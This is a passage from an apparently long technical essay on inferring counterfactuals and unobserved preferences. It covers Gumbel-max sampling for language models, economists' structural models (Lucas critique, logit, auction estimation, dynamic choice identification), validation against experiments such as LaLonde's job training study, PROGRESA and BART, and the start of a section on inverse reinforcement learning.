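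Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution if the model picks the word with the highest total of score plus noise, the noise is independent and identically distributed across words, and there are more than two words. Assuming that the model chooses words this way determines the counterfactual. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced this kind of process in 1927 as a model of human choice, and Ravfogel and colleagues say they rely on it mainly because of precedent. Other mechanisms are also stable and can give different counterfactuals.

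Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the Gumbel method is biased toward counterfactuals close to the original text. His own proposal covers changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model, such as the Louvre edit, for future work. To find out what a model might have written in reply to a different prompt, he would run it on that prompt. This is a fresh draw, like the one in the last row of the table, and it also works for commercial models whose sampling outsiders cannot inspect. He accepts that closeness is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. It is a handicap in a search for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Closeness seems desirable for detecting side effects, since two fresh draws from the same unedited model would already differ almost everywhere.

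Oberst and Sontag used the method to check treatment policies that a computer had learned. For each recorded patient in a simulation of sepsis care, they generated what would have happened under the learned policy, so that doctors could review the cases where this differed most from the recorded outcome. Every mechanism that fits the model's probabilities gives the same average result for the policy, but the results for individual patients depend on the mechanism. A hospital can therefore choose between two policies without considering how the noise works, but this matters to a doctor reading the charts of patients whom the new policy would supposedly have saved.

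## How do economists infer preferences that nobody observes?

A city that has never charged drivers has no data on outcomes under a charge, so an economist has nothing to reweight or adjust. But the city may have records of how people travelled when parking or petrol cost more, and she can use them to estimate how strongly drivers respond to cost. If drivers would respond the same way to the charge, she can predict how many would stop driving. In this kind of *structural estimation*, the economist uses a structural model in place of the missing data, so any error in the model carries over into the prediction.

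### Why not extrapolate from past behaviour?

The best-known argument for modelling preferences is the *Lucas critique*. In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models both to forecast national economies and to compare policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that the short-term forecasts were good but argued that the policy comparisons gave governments no useful information. People act on their expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations, so a relation that held under the old policy can fail under the new one.

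Consumer spending is his simplest example. Suppose a household spends 90% of what it regards as its long-run income. It estimates this from its past incomes, giving each year 70% as much weight as the year after it, and it values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. An economist who studies its records will find that an extra $100 of income raises its spending by about $30 in the same year. The government then announces a $100 payment. If the household knows the payment will come every year, it will spend $90 of the first one. If it knows there will be only one payment, it will spend about $5 this year and spread the rest over later years. An economist who relied on the relation in the records would predict $30 in both cases.

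Lucas also studied investment tax credits, which economists had evaluated as if firms expected every credit to be permanent. Firms that expect a credit to end hurry to invest before it does. For a credit that is typically available for one year after five years without it, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave. This assumes that firms can adjust their equipment within a year, and he expected a somewhat smaller ratio if they adjust more slowly.

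His third example is the *Phillips curve*, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, producers who see their own prices rise can't tell how much of the rise is general inflation, so they mistake some of it for extra demand and produce more. There would be a stable relation between inflation and output in the records. But a government that tried to exploit it by keeping inflation permanently higher would gain no extra output, because producers would come to expect the inflation.

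Lucas's alternative was to model people's decisions and work out how they change with the policy. He thought this was possible only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand, and that no model could predict the response to a series of arbitrary, unannounced policy changes. The method also requires something that stays the same when the policy changes, such as households' wish to spread their spending over time. A structural model's predictions would also be wrong if the policy changed people's tastes.

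### Choosing between a few options

Economists often study *discrete choices*, where people pick one of several options, such as driving or taking the bus. In a *random utility model*, the utility of option j is

U_j = v_j + ε_j

where v_j depends on recorded features, such as the fare, and ε_j stands for everything else that affects the choice. The person picks the option with the highest total. If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing j is

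P(j) = exp(v_j) / Σ_k exp(v_k)

This is the *logit* formula, which Daniel McFadden developed for economic choices and used to forecast ridership on a rail system before it opened. The Gumbel-max method of drawing a language model's next word has the same mathematical form. For two options, the formula simplifies to

ln[P(car) / P(bus)] = v_car − v_bus

so the choices directly reveal the difference between the two utilities.

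Suppose that 60% of commuters drive on routes where driving costs $4 more than the bus, and 50% drive where it costs $6 more. The log odds of driving are 0.41 on the first routes and 0 on the second, so each extra dollar lowers v_car − v_bus by about 0.2. A $5 charge, which nobody has paid yet, would raise the extra cost on the first routes to $9 and lower the log odds to −0.61, so we forecast that 35% of commuters there would drive. The forecast assumes that drivers treat the charge like any other cost, that the two groups of routes differ in no other way that matters, and that the roads don't become faster as other drivers leave them.

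We can't learn everything about v from commuters' choices. Adding 100 to the utility of both car and bus wouldn't change any choices, so we can't tell whether commuters enjoy their journeys or hate them. Doubling every v and ε wouldn't change any choices either. If Ann drives on 90% of days and Bob on 60%, Ann may have a stronger preference for driving, or Bob's choice may depend more on things that vary from day to day. Expressing utilities in dollars removes this ambiguity about scale. In this example, driving is worth $6 more than the bus to the typical commuter, because commuters split evenly when driving costs $6 more. But this doesn't tell us who cares more, because a dollar may matter more to Bob than to Ann.

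The shape of the distribution of ε is another assumption. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that it affects the result twice, first when the researcher estimates the utilities and again when she calculates what people would do under a new policy. A formula based on a normal distribution fits the same two groups of routes as perfectly as the logit formula does, and both forecast that 35% would drive after a $5 charge. But for a $20 charge, the logit forecast is 2.5% and the normal forecast is 1.1%. The forecast depends more on the choice of distribution when the policy is further from anything in the records.

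### Recovering values from bids

Steinhardt's timber seller needs to know what the timber is worth to each bidder. In a *first-price sealed-bid auction*, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder would make no profit if she bid her full value, so everybody bids less. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of values, whatever its shape. They assume that each bidder knows her own value and that bidders' values are independent.

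Let v be a bidder's value, b her bid and n the number of bidders. G(b) is the probability that any one rival bids less than b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, which measures how quickly G rises there. She beats all her rivals with probability G(b)^(n−1), so her expected profit is

(v − b) G(b)^(n−1)

A higher bid makes her more likely to win but reduces her profit if she does. At the best bid, these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

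v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b))

Analysts can estimate everything on the right side of the formula from the bids. *Structural Models of Auctions* explains that they estimate G from the share of bids below each level and g from a smoothed version of the data, then use the formula to turn every bid into a value. They don't have to work out the bidders' whole strategies first.

Suppose there are two bidders and bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. Then G(b) is b/50 and g(b) is 1/50, so G(b)/g(b) is b and the value is twice the bid. A bid of 30 implies a value of 60. A bidder with that value who bids 30 wins 60% of the time and makes 30 when she wins, for an average profit of 18. Bidding 29 or 31 would lower her average profit to 17.98. With three bidders and the same spread of bids, a bid of 30 would imply a value of only 45, because stronger competition makes people bid closer to their values.

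The seller can use these values to predict the effect of new rules. She currently earns an average of 33 per auction and is considering a reserve price of 50, below which she would refuse to sell. The values run from 0 to 100, and bidders with values above 50 would raise their bids. Someone with a value of 60 would now bid about 51. The seller would find a buyer 75% of the time and earn an average of 42, counting the auctions with no sale. If she extrapolated from the old bids, none of which was higher than 50, she would wrongly predict almost no sales because, as Lucas argued, people change their behavior when the rules change.

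The formula also assumes that bidders care only about their average profit. A *risk-averse* bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, so she bids closer to her value. If her utility is the square root of her profit, the gap between her value and her bid is half as large, and a bid of 30 implies a value of 45 instead of 60. Such bidders with values between 0 and 75 would produce the same bids as risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 100. We couldn't determine which explanation is right by observing more auctions with the same rules and the same two kinds of bidder. But if the bidders are risk-averse, a seller who sets a reserve of 50 would find a buyer only 56% of the time.

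An *ascending* auction could settle this. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value, however risk-averse one is. The average price would be 33 if values run up to 100 and 25 if they run up to 75. Campo, Guerre and colleagues, in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, instead restrict the form of the utility function so that they can estimate risk aversion and values together. They illustrate their method on US Forest Service timber sales, testing whether the bidders were risk-neutral.

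Collusion causes the opposite error. Suppose three companies bid for a piece of forest, but two have secretly agreed that one of them will submit a sham bid too low to win. The other colluder knows it has only one real rival, whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. If it bids 30, its value is 60. An analyst who estimates G correctly from the serious bids but assumes all three companies are competing will infer a value of 45, because she attributes to a low value what is due to weak competition.

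Timber was well suited to testing these methods because sellers have used both sealed-bid and ascending auctions for similar goods, and because mistakes about bidders' values are costly. The textbook chapter *Estimating Auction Models* uses timber sales to test whether loggers bid rationally in sealed-bid auctions and whether they colluded in ascending ones. One possible check on rationality is that someone with a higher value should bid more, so if the formula assigns a lower value to a higher bid, at least one assumption is wrong. But bids can pass this check even when an assumption is false. The evenly spread bids, for example, pass whether we assume the bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

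### Choices that affect the future

A commuter who takes the bus today can still drive tomorrow, but many choices have lasting consequences. John Rust's classic study from 1987 concerned when to replace the engine of a bus. A new engine is expensive now and saves money later, so the decision depends on future costs as well as present ones. In models of this kind, the value of option a in situation x, leaving out the random term, is

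v_a(x) = π_a(x) + β E[V(x′) | a, x]

π_a(x) is the immediate payoff, such as the cost of the new engine. β is the *discount factor*, the weight on the next period relative to this one. V(x′) is the value of being in the next situation, x′, and choosing well from then on.

Choices again reveal only the difference in value between two options, and now they don't show how much of that difference comes from the immediate payoff and how much from the future. Rust proved in 1994 that many different payoff functions fit the same behaviour, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 how many payoffs remain free. With two options in each of six situations, the researcher has to find twelve payoffs from only six choice probabilities. Six payoffs remain free, even if the researcher knows the discount factor β and the distribution of the random terms.

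Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, illustrate this with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. It pays 9 to enter and 5.5 in fixed costs for each further period in the market, and gets 10 for its equipment when it leaves. β is 0.95. Researchers seldom have data on any of these three amounts, so they usually assume that either the resale value (called the *scrap value*) or the fixed cost is zero, and estimate the others. All three rows of this table predict exactly the same behaviour:

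| | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Scrap value assumed to be zero | −0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed cost assumed to be zero | 113.5 | 0 | 120 |

The rows differ by something like a refundable deposit. Suppose the firm pays an extra 9.5 when it enters, earns interest of 0.5 in each further period, and gets 10 back in the period when it leaves. At this discount factor, the deposit is worth exactly what it costs, so it doesn't affect any decision. Adding this deposit to the second row gives the first row, and adding one eleven times as large to the first row gives the third. There is a similar ambiguity in inferring an agent's goal by inverse reinforcement learning.

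When people make a one-off choice, we can set the utility of one option to zero without affecting any comparison between options. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that this is also the usual approach in dynamic models, but is not harmless there. In the second row, setting one option's utility to zero has turned an entry cost of 9 into a small reward for entering.

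The discount factor, which is the weight a firm puts on future profits, is also hard to infer. A firm may stay out of a market because entry is expensive or because it cares little about future profits. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar showed that researchers can't use choices to distinguish these explanations unless they restrict the preferences in some way. The 2025 paper adds new results on which restrictions are enough.

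Economists can infer more when people choose an amount as well as an option, such as how much to spend and whether to work. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) studies such choices. The amounts typically reveal *marginal* utility, the value of spending a little more. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues caution that continuous choices reveal how payoffs change but not their level, so some predictions would still be impossible.

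### Correct predictions from the wrong payoffs

A researcher who can't recover the payoffs can still predict the effect of a policy if every payoff function that fits the behaviour gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested two subsidies on their simulated firm. One cuts the entry cost by a fixed 0.9, and the other cuts it by 10%, which is the same amount when the true cost is 9. Before the subsidy, the firm enters 73.0% of the time when market conditions are poor.

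| | Entry after a cut of 0.9 | Entry after a cut of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed to be zero | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed to be zero | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The models all predict the effect of the fixed cut exactly, even the one with a negative entry cost. They don't reliably predict the effect of the percentage cut. The model with the negative entry cost gets the direction wrong, because a negative cost is a reward for entering, and taking 10% off that reward makes entry less attractive.

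The deposit explains the difference. A fixed cut doesn't change the deposit, so the deposit still doesn't affect any decision. A percentage cut reduces the deposit that the firm pays on entry but not the refund it gets on leaving, so a larger deposit now makes entry more attractive. The prediction therefore depends on the size of the deposit, which economists can't infer from the firm's past behaviour.

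The general condition takes a little algebra. List the payoffs of options a and b in every situation as π_a and π_b. The firm's behaviour links the two lists:

π_a = Aπ_b + c, where A = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_b)^(−1)

F_a and F_b contain the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one after choosing a or b, and I is the identity matrix. We can calculate A and c from the data, but π_b remains unknown. Suppose that a policy changes the payoffs to H_aπ_a + g_a and H_bπ_b + g_b. The g terms are fixed amounts, and the H terms are matrices that rescale or mix the old payoffs. The same kind of link must hold under the policy, with a new c that depends on the new behaviour:

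H_aπ_a + g_a = A(H_bπ_b + g_b) + c_new

Substituting for π_a gives

c_new = (H_aA − AH_b)π_b + known terms

The new behaviour is identified if and only if the unknown π_b drops out, which means that

H_aA = AH_b

For a fixed subsidy, H_a and H_b are both the identity matrix, so the condition holds. A percentage cut in the entry cost changes H_a but not H_b. The condition then becomes H_aA = A, which fails because A is invertible and H_a is no longer the identity. A researcher can check the condition before estimating any payoffs.

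Economists can identify how people would respond to only a few kinds of payoff changes regardless of how likely each situation is to lead to another. A policy can add known amounts to payoffs, multiply all payoffs by the same number, or add the same number to all of them. It can also remove an option if the remaining options still lead to the same situations with the same probabilities. Rust wanted to know how often companies would replace bus engines at different prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this can be identified if the replacement cost rises by a known dollar amount, but not if an unknown cost rises by a percentage, for example because wages rise.

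Steinhardt considered a latent variable good if it predicted accurately in many counterfactual worlds. In the firm example, a model can predict accurately in a large family of worlds, covering every possible fixed subsidy, and still give the entry cost the wrong sign. Predicting behaviour correctly also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of *welfare*, meaning how much better off the policy makes the firm. If a policy doubled every payoff, all three models would predict the same behaviour but give different estimates of how much a firm already in the market would gain.

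Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. They compared a model that assumed zero costs for switching away from crops with one that used the resale price of land to estimate those costs. Both models gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which would make it more expensive to plant crops year after year, the first model predicted more cropland and the second predicted less. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also used the resale prices to reject the assumption of zero costs, although this test depends on prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owners.

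When a prediction isn't identified, a researcher can report every answer that fits the data. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, developed a practical way to calculate such ranges. They applied it to 64 Colombian knitting mills between 1981 and 1991, for which an earlier study by Das, Roberts and Tybout had compared three export subsidies. The table shows the estimated export revenue for each peso of subsidy:

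| Assumptions | Subsidy on export revenue | Subsidy on fixed costs | Subsidy on entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are not negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| Also, limits on profits and entry costs | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| Also, scrap value is the same in all market conditions | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it changes payoffs by amounts researchers can calculate from recorded sales. It ranks first once the second set of assumptions is added. Das, Roberts and Tybout ranked fixed-cost subsidies above entry subsidies, but that ranking also requires the last assumption, and nobody has the data on the mills' scrap values to test it. These ranges also leave out sampling error. With so few mills, the 90% confidence intervals for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies (11.0 to 13.7 and 5.0 to 13.6) overlap even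 under the strongest assumptions.

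## How accurate are these inferences when experiments check them?

Researchers usually can't test assumptions such as unconfoundedness in their own data, but they can test a whole method by using it to estimate an effect that a randomised experiment has also measured. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption was wrong.

### A job-training programme

Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and drug addicts. The organisers randomly assigned about half the people in the study to a control group. Among the 722 men whose data LaLonde used, training raised 1978 earnings by $886.

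LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. The table shows some of his estimates, which Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint in a review of four decades of work on his data:

| Method | Real control group | First survey (2,490 men) | Second survey (15,922 men) |
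|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The methods all give similar estimates with the real control group, but with the surveys their estimates range from a large loss to a gain twice the true size. The men in the two surveys had earned an average of $19,000 and $14,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment, so the methods had to extrapolate a long way. Tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing between them.

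In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, including 185 who got the training, and compared the trained men only with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates were close to the experimental result for this group, a gain of $1,794.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with about ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. When they compared the 185 men with the larger survey, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to $1,794. Restricting the comparison to men with good overlap brought the estimates closer together, around the experimental result. With the smaller survey, improving the overlap also brought the estimates closer together, but they showed a loss. The experiment showed a gain of $306 for the same men, though neither estimate was precise enough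 to rule out the other. In LaLonde's original sample, which lacks the 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were also negative.

Good overlap therefore makes the choice of method less important, but it doesn't remove a hidden confounder. A *placebo test* can help detect one by estimating the effect of the training on something it can't have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data gave an effect close to zero, as they should, but every method gave a large negative effect on the survey data, even with the larger survey. The test is somewhat harsh because it can't adjust for 1975 earnings, which may be the variable that makes the main analysis accurate. Still, an economist with only the survey data would have had good reason to distrust an estimate that was in fact correct.

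Imbens and Xu call the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's sample with the larger survey an outlier, and warn that it may have given researchers false confidence. Even in that sample, the methods were poor at identifying who benefits. Estimates for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey data before Imbens and Xu improved the overlap.

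They cite a more favourable case, a study of how lottery prizes affected people's later earnings. The study had data on six years of earnings before the win and passed its placebo tests.

### Advertisements on Facebook

LaLonde had only a handful of facts about each man, but Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had more than 5,000 features, including users' interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how they would respond to an advertisement. They studied 663 advertising experiments, half of which involved more than about 7 million users. In each, Facebook had withheld the advertisement from a random control group.

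To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, they ignored the control group. They compared users who saw the advertisement with users who were eligible to see it but didn't, and adjusted for the recorded features in two ways. One was matching, which compares users who had similar chances of seeing the advertisement. The other was double machine learning, a close relative of the doubly robust methods that Shpitser recommended. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement increased an action among people who saw it:

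| Action | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison of the two groups. But even the better method's answer differed significantly from the experiment's about three times in four. An advertiser who relied on it would typically believe advertisements were several times as effective as they were.

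Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Each time a user loads a page, Facebook holds an auction among advertisers. The result depends on their bids and on Facebook's latest predictions about that user, but Facebook does not keep most of this information. The thousands of variables available to the researchers therefore left out much of what determined who saw the advertisement, whereas in the invented drug example the one recorded variable was all the doctors had acted on. Bottou and colleagues did better on Bing because they had randomised the reserves themselves.

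The errors were smaller when advertisers were looking for new customers than when they were targeting people who had already shown an interest. They were also smaller when more of the eligible users had not seen the advertisement, which left more people to compare with. But Gordon and colleagues found no type of campaign for which the methods were reliable.

### A railway nobody had ridden

In both cases, the researchers had data on people who had received the treatment. McFadden had no such data when he used his logit model to forecast how many people would use BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. He fitted the model to a survey of travellers' existing journeys and applied it to the new trains. His team interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running.

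Official forecasters predicted in 1973 that BART would carry 15% of trips to work. McFadden predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%, according to his own account in Access Magazine. Planners had based the official figure loosely on a *gravity model*, which predicts travel between two districts from their sizes and the travel time between them. Overestimates were common in that period. A 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the United States found that forecasts had exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%, according to *Scaling the Summit* in Transfers Magazine.

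McFadden's method had an advantage because, although BART was new, commuters already made choices that involved fares, waiting and walking. He could learn from those choices how much each mattered.

He admits, however, that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus once BART was running. The first error would tend to raise the forecast of BART's share and the second to lower it, so they may have partly cancelled out. The accurate total is therefore better evidence for the forecast than for the estimated preferences behind it.

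### A school subsidy in Mexico

A stricter test came from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families whose children attend school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 506 rural villages to receive the programme or serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) built a structural model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted it to data from the control villages, and from the treatment villages before payments began, so none of the families in the data had received a subsidy.

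Todd and Wolpin had no school fees they could use to estimate the effect of a subsidy. But children who attended school gave up wages, and those wages varied. If parents see a peso of subsidy as making up for a peso of lost wages, their response to wages shows how they would respond to the subsidy. The subsidy was also modest compared with these wages, paying at most 255 pesos a month per child, while working 15-year-olds earned about 750 on average.

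They then compared the model's predictions with attendance in the villages that received the programme. For children aged 12 to 15, the results in 1998 were:

| | Girls, measured | Girls, predicted | Boys, measured | Boys, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With subsidy | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Without subsidy | 66.5% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Effect, in points | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |

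The measured rates without the subsidy come from the control villages. Todd and Wolpin conclude that the model predicted attendance accurately, though better for girls than for boys. The first row supports this, but the match for boys depends on two offsetting errors. The model underestimates boys' attendance without the subsidy and overestimates the subsidy's effect.

Other estimates from the experimental data are as high as 11.5 points for girls and 6.8 for boys. Compared with these, the prediction for girls looks good, but the prediction for boys is still too high. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the comparison covers only a few hundred children from landless families. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the measured effect for boys was larger and close to the effect for girls.

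They also used the model to compare programmes that the government had not tried, so the experiment did not test these predictions. The model predicted that moving the money for grades 3 to 5 to the higher grades would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at a similar cost, and that a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would raise the share of children who do so by about ten percentage points. I trust the first prediction more, because it involves payments of roughly the size the experiment tested. The bonus is about two and a half times what the average parents in the data earned in a year, and no family had faced a choice like that.

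### Neural networks trained to estimate effects

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to estimate the effects of interventions from observational data. They generated millions of random causal models, simulated observational data and intervention results from each, and trained a transformer to predict the results from the data. Given a new dataset, the network estimates an effect in one step, without needing the user to supply a causal graph. On more than 1,000 simulated datasets, it did about as well as methods given the correct graph.

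This does not get around the causal hierarchy theorem, and Robertson and colleagues say their result does not make every effect estimable. Suppose we give such a network the records of the two coins that agree on 80% of tosses, and X causes Y in half the matching simulations while a hidden third coin drives both in the rest. If someone places X heads up, the chance that Y lands heads is 0.8 under the first mechanism and 0.5 under the second. The network's best estimate is the average, 0.65, which is wrong under either mechanism. A well-trained network's output should reflect this uncertainty, and Robertson and colleagues found signs that theirs does.

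The assumptions are now built into the simulator that generates the training data. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a similar result for CausalPFN, another network of this type. As the amount of data grows, its estimates converge on the true effects for almost every process in its training distribution, but only if that distribution identifies the effects. The paper also notes that the margins of error from such networks can be too narrow.

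*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) compared several networks on simulated data modelled on LaLonde's, with mixed results. CausalPFN's estimate of the average effect was off by 17% with the larger survey as the comparison group, and overall it ranked close to a carefully tuned conventional method. Do-PFN and a third network, CausalFM, were off by about 90% because they consistently predicted effects close to zero.

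*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) also used data from three real trials. It tested how well each method estimated the treatment's effect on an outcome recorded before treatment, where the correct answer is zero. CausalFM did best on one trial. Standard causal methods built on TabPFN, a network trained only for prediction, did best on the other two. Even with the same version of TabPFN, the best causal method varied between datasets.

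These tests are easier than LaLonde's. Simulators of this kind usually generate both the treatment and the outcome from recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounder, and the trials assigned treatment at random. A network that does well on these tests could still fail on Facebook's data, which lacks a record of the auctions.

### Why preferences are harder to check

LaLonde could check his estimates against the trial's figure of $886 because earnings are on record and the training was randomly assigned. But no trial can measure how much a Mexican family values schooling. Todd and Wolpin's model divides families into three types with different preferences, and places 56% of them in the type that values schooling most. The experiment can't confirm that division, because it measured school attendance, and families with quite different preferences could have produced the same attendance.

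PROGRESA is also a fairly easy test of a model's payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that a model with badly wrong payoffs can still predict the effect of a policy that adds a known amount to them. A fixed payment for attending school is close to such a policy in Todd and Wolpin's model, because the value of money to a family there is nearly proportional to the amount.

After BART opened, McFadden saw from how people travelled that he had misjudged their willingness to walk. He says researchers can now forecast demand for new products much better by also asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. Both kinds of evidence can show that an estimate of a preference is wrong, but researchers still have to judge whether a commuter who drives to the station dislikes walking or doesn't know about the footpath.

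## Can goals be inferred by watching behaviour in many situations?

Economists usually estimate a few numbers from behaviour, such as the value commuters put on an hour of travel. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a machine-learning method meant to infer an agent's whole *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical value to each state or action. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described the problem in 1998, has proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

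An IRL problem has a set of states, such as the possible positions and speeds of a car, and a set of actions, such as steering and braking. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Its discount factor, β in the economists' models, is written γ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a good policy, whereas in IRL the computer starts from the policy, or from a record of actions, and searches for the reward function R.

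Steinhardt and Evans, in a sequel to Steinhardt's post on latent variables, give the Bayesian version of the problem:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward function R was before any actions were observed, and the other terms are how likely each recorded action would be if R were correct. Suppose a driver is either in a hurry or wants a smooth ride, and both are equally plausible. If hurried drivers brake late at 80% of junctions and the others at 30%, the probability of braking late at three out of three junctions is 51.2% for a hurried driver and 2.7% for the other kind. After three late stops, the probability that the driver is in a hurry is therefore 95%.

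The 80% and 30% come from a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The simplest such model is that the agent always takes the best action. *Boltzmann rationality* makes better actions more likely but allows mistakes:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. This is the logit formula again, with future rewards included. In a related model, *causal entropy*, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

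### What one maze leaves open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent, which we can think of as a mouse, in a maze. From every starting point, it takes a shortest route to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x has food, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of these routes, has a smaller piece. A mouse that wanted nothing could also behave this way, because every route would be equally good to it.

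Moving the walls of the maze helps us infer the mouse's goals, while watching it longer in the same maze doesn't. If x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the mouse goes to y and stays, then y must be rewarding. How rewarding it must be depends on the mouse's patience. With a discount factor of 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or 21%, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x. With a discount factor of 0.9, y must be worth at least 48% as much.

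Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental* because new experiments can remove it, and they call ambiguity that no experiment can remove *representational*. Representational ambiguity includes the choice of zero point and units, which was also undetermined for the commuters' utilities. Amin and Singh treat this choice as superficial and rescale all rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1.

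### Measuring a preference with gambles

On this scale, we can measure how much someone values a prize by offering her gambles. Let the best prize be a car, the worst a mug, and the middling one a holiday. She can have the holiday for certain, or a ticket that wins the car with probability p and the mug otherwise. The ticket is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If she takes the holiday whenever p is below 70% and the ticket whenever p is above 70%, we can infer from her choices alone that the holiday's utility to her is 0.7.

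A single choice could not have shown this, because preferring the holiday to a 50% chance of the car shows only that the holiday is worth more than 0.5. Each new offer narrows the range, and if each one halves it, seven offers are enough to find the value to within 0.01. Richens and Everitt did the reverse in the coin example, where they knew the stakes and used a switching point to infer a probability.

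Amin and Singh's algorithm does this for every state at once. It compares states in knockout rounds to find the best and worst, then offers the agent a gamble between those two in each of the other states. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. About 20 experiments would be enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01.

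However, the experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any state with any probability, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Their method chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

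Using the gamble to measure value also requires the person to weigh prizes by their true probabilities. If she treats a 70% chance as 60% and values the holiday at 0.6, she will make the same choices as someone who weighs the chance correctly and values the holiday at 0.7.

### Comparing two environments

Researchers can rarely redesign a person's world, but they may be able to watch her in more than one. Imagine a student who studies on 73% of evenings for a course where studying raises her chance of passing by 50 percentage points. Let e be how much more she enjoys studying than relaxing, and g the value she puts on passing. With β set to 1, the logit formula gives

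ln[P(study) / P(relax)] = e + 0.5g = 1

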